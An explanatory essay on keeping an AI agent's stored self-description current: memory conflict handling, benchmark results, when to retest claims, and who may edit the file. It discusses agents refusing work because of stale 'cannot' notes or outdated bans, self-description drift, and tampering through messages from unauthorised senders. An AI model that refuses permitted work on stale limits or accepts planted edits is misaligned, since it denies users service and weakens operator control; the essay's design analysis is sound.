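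An interval also stays open until someone reports a change, and an office that installs a document reader may not tell the agent. When a new statement does arrive, it should not always replace the old one. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes replacement from two other kinds of conflict, correction and coexistence in different contexts. If a password caused the March failure, "I cannot read PDF files" was never true, and an interval from March to October would wrongly record it as true for those months. If a sub-agent without an email tool writes "I cannot send email", the main agent's claim that it can is still correct.

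*MoM* (2026) describes a memory with separate operations for replacing a statement and for marking one as wrong. When two messages name different meeting rooms and nothing shows which takes precedence, the system keeps both and records the conflict as unresolved. A similar record of conflicting statements about whether an agent can open PDFs would give the agent a reason to try opening one.

### Rules in code

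A simpler method is to have ordinary code retire the old value. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes MemStrata, which turns suitable statements into a subject, a relation and a value, such as (service, runs on port, 8080). If the store already has a different value for the same subject and relation, the code closes the old record and opens a new one without using a language model. Statements that don't fit this pattern go through a less reliable check based on similarity and a model's judgement.

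Yadav argues that similarity alone can't distinguish contradictions from duplicates. In a set of 98 pairs of statements, contradictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to the original, and duplicates had 0.80. Changing one number, or "can" to "cannot", alters a sentence's wording less than rephrasing it does.

MemStrata answered 95% to 100% of questions correctly on four sets of changing software facts, compared with 20% to 43% for plain similarity search. Both methods took about 2.1 seconds to retrieve results, while methods that had a language model check the results took 16 to 18 seconds. When Yadav removed the rule, average accuracy fell from 99% to 33%.

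These are a vendor's results from testing a 7-billion-parameter model on short template sentences. The comparison also favoured the rule, because the old and new statements differed only in their value, and plain search had no information about their order.

The rule depends on recognising that two statements concern the same thing. *TASK Memory* (2026) reports that replacing memories by address alone, without a model to judge whether they conflict, wrongly retired 47% of them when they all shared a subject. Claims in a self-description also share a subject, so this method could retire "I can read PDFs" when the agent learns that it can send email. In the same study, using both the address and a model's judgement reduced outdated answers from 54.7% to 10.0% in one setup with Qwen3-8B, though it still made more mistakes than a version with perfect links between old and new facts.

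### What the fix costs

*StaleBench* measures how much accuracy depends on recognising that two statements are about the same fact. It uses 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as a cyclist's team, with dates from Wikidata. The statements enter the memory store in order, and the correct answer to each question is the current value, which the question does not name. The 468 test facts are about people and organisations, not agents.

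In the benchmark, two models also answered questions using the first five search results. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the current fact came first, and the percentage each model answered correctly with and without the year beside each statement.

| What the system did | Current fact first | Qwen2.5 14B, no years | GLM-4.6, no years | Qwen2.5 14B, years | GLM-4.6, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
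| Kept everything, ranked by similarity | 46.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| The same, with the newest of the top results first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Kept everything, matched names in the question | 98.9% | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| The same, but replaced old versions | 98.9% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

The last two systems returned the same first result for every question. When the statements had no years, the outdated ones further down the list lowered Qwen's score by 65.6 percentage points and GLM's by 29.5. Qwen did worse with the newest statement first than with plain search. When the researcher reversed the order, Qwen did better than with plain search, which suggests that it gave more weight to statements near the end of the list.

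Showing the year nearly closed the gap, with almost no overhead. It probably would have helped plain search in Yadav's comparison too. But it works only if the dates are right, and the two Mem0 releases that *StaleBench* tested return no date showing when a memory was valid. Replacing old versions also cut the store from 995 statements to about 465, but it can fail to match two versions of a fact or merge two different facts.

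To measure that risk, *StaleBench* replaced full names with short forms after the first mention, so that "Marcelo Ebrard" became "Ebrard" or "M. Ebrard".

| How the system matched statements | Current fact first, full names | Current fact first, short names |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Similarity of meaning | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Approximate name | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| Name, with a list of short forms | 97.2% | 77.6% |
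| Approximate name, in statements and questions | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| Perfect matching of statements | 97.9% | 82.7% |

(Perfect matching doesn't give a perfect score because the system still has to find the right statement for each question.)

An agent's notes about an ability may be hard to match with each other because they can use different names for it, such as "PDF files", "attachments" and "the document reader". A list of abbreviations would not connect these names. A harness could avoid part of the problem by giving each kind of task a fixed identifier and requiring every capability claim to use one.

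Products can also lose their safeguards between versions. *StaleBench* found no trace in Mem0 2.0.11 of the step in which a model decides whether to add or update a fact. The text of Mem0's first result was current for 48.0% of questions, about the same as for plain search. ERASE, a method in which a model reviews the five nearest stored facts whenever a new one arrives, put the current fact first 95.3% of the time with GLM-4.6 as the reviewer and 85.3% with Qwen2.5 14B. Qwen also deleted some facts about people whom the new statement didn't mention. These tests used only 150 facts, but they suggest that it is risky to let a weak model edit an agent's notes unsupervised.

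### Adding a level of confidence

A memory system can also treat a statement as more or less probable. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes Nous, which stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates it with Bayes' rule. Suppose the possible values are "can read PDFs" and "cannot read PDFs", and the system assumes that any observation has a 1% chance of being wrong. If "can" starts at 5%, one success raises it to

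0.99 × 0.05 / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 0.84

With these settings, a single observation of a value makes it the most probable if its probability before was above about 1%. The method therefore often gives the same answer as a rule that keeps the newest value. On part of LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, Singh found that replacing the Bayesian update with that rule did not reduce accuracy.

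The update helped only when the system had information about how reliable each observation was. On a benchmark that Singh built from contradictory and outdated statements about the world, it scored 100, compared with 67 for keeping the newest value and 90 for a language model reading the raw memory. Singh estimated reliability from wording, such as whether a speaker sounded unsure. This method would not catch the office's false note, "I cannot read PDF files", because its wording expresses no doubt.

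Outcomes are better evidence. *Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes BEAM, which represents the usefulness of each stored lesson with a Beta distribution. Its parameters, *α* for favourable evidence and *β* for unfavourable evidence, both start at 1, and its mean is *α*/(*α* + *β*). If a system simply counted outcomes, one success in one try would give a mean of 2/3, while 97 successes in 100 would give 98/102, or about 0.96. The distribution also shows that the first estimate is much less certain.

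BEAM trains a small model to estimate *α* and *β* for each lesson and task, then picks lessons by drawing at random from the distributions, so it sometimes tries a lesson that has had little testing. On five benchmarks of reasoning and coding, it averaged 53.4% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 49.5% for the best competing memory system, and 54.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 52.1%. To find out which lessons helped, BEAM repeats each task once for every lesson it used, leaving that lesson out, so a task that used five lessons needs five extra runs.

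BEAM measures whether a lesson is useful, not whether it is true. Its formula gives a lesson partial credit when a task succeeds both with and without it, so a false note about PDFs could earn credit on tasks that involve no PDFs.

An agent could store its capability claims as counts, such as "Model B extracted 19 of 20 letters correctly". Each new model would get a new count. The agent would still need deliberate tests, because it collects no outcomes for tasks it never attempts.

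### Claims the agent can look up

A claim is easiest to keep current if it is generated when needed instead of stored. The harness already has the model's name and the list of enabled tools, so it can write statements about them at every launch, as OpenClaw does. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) similarly tells its models to recompute any value that depends on other values and never quote an old result. The claim "I can read PDFs" depends on the tool list in the same way.

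Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* applies this principle to Claude Code. The agent leaves out of its notes what it can derive from the code, and its /doctor command can check a shared CLAUDE.md and propose cuts. The command suggests removing directory layouts and dependency lists while keeping pitfalls and the reasons behind decisions. Anthropic also asks users to review their instruction files periodically and remove outdated lines. UT Austin's *Repository memory*, a set of course slides on coding agents, recommends turning an instruction into an automatic test whenever software can detect a violation. Neither document gives measurements of how well the advice works.

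Generating the claims in a self-description takes some code and a few tokens per session, and it can reduce the savings from reusing an unchanged prompt. A listed tool may still fail, and claims about skills have to come from tests.

### When is a check worth its cost?

The following calculation uses invented numbers. Suppose claims have a half-life of 90 days, so half of them are false after 90 days, and the chance of becoming false is the same every day. The probability that a claim is false after *t* days is

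*P*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/90)

After 30 days, *P* is about 0.21. Suppose also that relying on a false claim costs 10 units and a check costs 1. Using the 30-day-old claim unchecked has an expected cost of 2.1, so a check is worthwhile. The two costs are equal when *P* is 0.1, which happens after

90 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 14 days

The result depends heavily on how bad an error would be. If an error is 100 times as bad as having to make a check, checking becomes worthwhile after little more than a day. If it is only twice as bad, checking becomes worthwhile after 90 days. The calculation covers a single use of the claim and assumes that the check is always right. If one check serves many later uses, it becomes worthwhile sooner.

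What happens to a claim after it becomes false also matters. Nous treats an old claim as uncertain rather than wrong, so it lets confidence fade towards an even split between the possible values. With two possible values and the same half-life, a 30-day-old claim would have only a 0.10 chance of being false, and a check would be worthwhile after about 29 days.

Most capability claims become false when someone changes the model, a tool or a permission, so a constant daily risk describes them poorly. Suppose the office replaces its model every 90 days and nothing else affects a claim. A check every 14 days would run six times between replacements, usually find no change, and discover a replacement's effects a week late on average. A check triggered by the replacement would run once, before the new model reads the old claim.

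Triggers work only for changes that someone or something reports. As the calendar experiment showed, a service can rename a field without returning an error, and a provider can change the model behind a name. Occasional scheduled checks are therefore still useful for remote services, while a claim about a model's skill usually doesn't need rechecking until the next release.

### Retesting after a change

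UT Austin's slides advise developers to update or delete a note in the same change that makes it false. For example, a programmer who fixes a bug should also delete the instruction to work around it. The equivalent for an agent is reviewing its self-description as part of installing a tool or switching models. This advice is also based on practice.

A harness can make the review manageable by storing the model's version with every claim. When the version changes, ordinary code can mark all claims about skills as untested. Claims about the north office or the password on a file can stay as they are.

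The test needed depends on the claim. A claim about a tool may need only one call and a check that the result is right. Such a check was also among the remedies that worked in *Experience Rot*. A claim that the agent cannot do something needs more than one attempt. If the new model succeeds half the time, one attempt will wrongly confirm the old limit half the time, while three attempts will all fail one time in eight. A claim that the agent can do something needs even more attempts, because 19 successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate from about 75% to nearly 100%.

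Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, proposes asking an agent a fixed set of questions, condensing the answers into a short code and comparing it with an earlier one. A large difference would indicate that the agent's behaviour had drifted, but Menon doesn't report testing the procedure. Upgrades are supposed to change behaviour, so a large difference wouldn't show which claims in the agent's self-description had become false. Testing each claim on suitable tasks would show that.

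If there isn't time to test everything, the agent shouldn't be left to choose freely what to test. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, agents inherited six short notes about a business and could check the sources of two. One note described a discount that had gone badly and banned its reuse, though a later record had withdrawn the ban. The agents checked that note in only 20% of runs, compared with 67% when the note contained no ban. Where the ban was out of date, 77% of their decisions still followed it.

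Showing the date of the latest source record beside each note made no clear difference. In a store with three notes that stated a limit or prohibition, a one-sentence instruction to prefer such notes raised the number of decisions that matched the current record from 16 of 150 to all 150. The outdated ban happened to cover the most tempting action, so the instruction may work less well in other cases. Without the instruction, agents that could check four out of six notes chose the crucial one 89% of the time.

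The experiment was about business rules in scripted scenarios, not the agent's abilities. But the instruction also suits claims about ability, for a different reason. Ordinary work is least likely to expose a false "I cannot", so a harness with time for only a few tests should start with those claims.

### The document agent's claims, rewritten

The table rewrites the five statements that the insurance office's agent read on 7 October. The test results and counts are invented.

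| Rewritten claim | Source and date | Model | Evidence | Retest when | Keep in the file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The harness calls Model B." | Harness settings, 7 October 2026 | Model B | The name in the request | Each launch | No, the harness can insert it |
| "The agent extracted text correctly from 19 of 20 scanned letters." | Employee's test, 6 October 2026 | Model B | Letters with known text | The model, tool or permissions change | Yes |
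| "One request can hold a million tokens." | Provider's service, 7 October 2026 | Model B | Published limit | The model or harness settings change | No, the agent can query the provider |
| "The document reader did not open claim-4471.pdf, which needed a password." | Tool log, 12 March 2026 | Model A | One failed call | The reader changes | No, the tool list shows that it reads PDFs |
| "The progress log lists 212 August claims as summarised." | Agent's log, 29 September 2026 | Model B | Nobody has compared the log with the folder | Before anyone relies on it | Yes, until someone compares them |

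The office should delete three of the five from the file, because the agent can look up the answers. The PDF record can stay in an archive that the agent searches only when it needs to know what happened. The archive would also help if someone later asked whether the reader accepts files with passwords.

Each rewritten claim names the model, tool or record it is about instead of beginning with "I", so a reader can see what would have to change to make it false. The fourth is no longer a general claim about PDFs, and the fifth names August, so it will refer to the same month whenever it is read.

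A file with hundreds of fully detailed claims would be long, and Anthropic warns that Claude follows long instruction files less reliably. The harness could store the details separately and load only each claim, its date and any warning that it needs testing. The model would then have less information to process, which is useful because smaller models made poor use of sources and dates when old and new statements appeared together.

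### Who should be allowed to edit it?

An agent that has just opened a PDF is best placed to correct a note that it can't. If the correction takes a week to approve, an office that receives two PDFs a day from customers could turn away 14 of them in the meantime. But the same agent could have written the false note, so its correction could be wrong too.

UT Austin's slides divide the work between people and the agent. The agent proposes where to store a fact, checks the files and commands that a note mentions, and removes guidance that its own changes have made invalid. People decide what to keep permanently, review instructions that affect later work, and settle conflicts. The table extends this division to four parties. It is an untested suggestion based on what each party can observe.

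| Editor | What they know best | Likely mistake | Suggested rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | What happened in the session | Turning one failure into a general limit | Add dated observations; correct a claim after a test |
| User | Whether the work was good enough | Blaming the wrong cause | Edit preferences; report errors |
| Operator | The current model, tools and permissions | Leaving old text in place after an upgrade | Approve general claims; set permissions |
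| Developer | How the model or tool should work | Overlooking the local setup | Write default text and tool descriptions |

Claude Code already separates some of these roles. For example, an organisation can install a CLAUDE.md that users can't exclude. This protects important rules, but an outdated sentence in the file can reach every session on every machine until an administrator changes it.

When an agent can freely edit its self-description, the main risk is drift. In each session the agent reads what it wrote earlier and may overstate it slightly, and after many edits the description may have little to do with any test result. Keeping old versions lets people see these changes. Menon's software, soul.py, stores the agent's identity in one file and its growing log of interactions in another, and users can inspect both and track changes with ordinary version control. Nous goes further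 by recording every change in belief along with the text that prompted it, so a person can trace how a claim became more certain.

Tampering is a risk because an agent reads messages and documents from people who have no right to change its self-description. Confident wording does not protect against this, since Singh's system gave a reliability of 0.96 to a false statement that was confidently phrased. Singh's remedy is to score both the source and the wording and use the lower score. Under this rule, a customer's message could prompt the agent to test a claim but could not by itself replace the claim. The rule works only if the system keeps track of the source when the agent summarises the message, and Singh did not build that part.

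Correcting a self-description immediately is safest when a test can settle the claim, which is not true of permissions. If the agent's file says "You cannot publish to the company server" and an attempt to publish succeeds, the agent has shown that it is able to publish, but not that it is allowed to. The file should therefore use "cannot" for what the agent is unable to do and "must not" for what it is forbidden to do. The agent can correct a "cannot" after a successful test, but only the operator should change a "must not".
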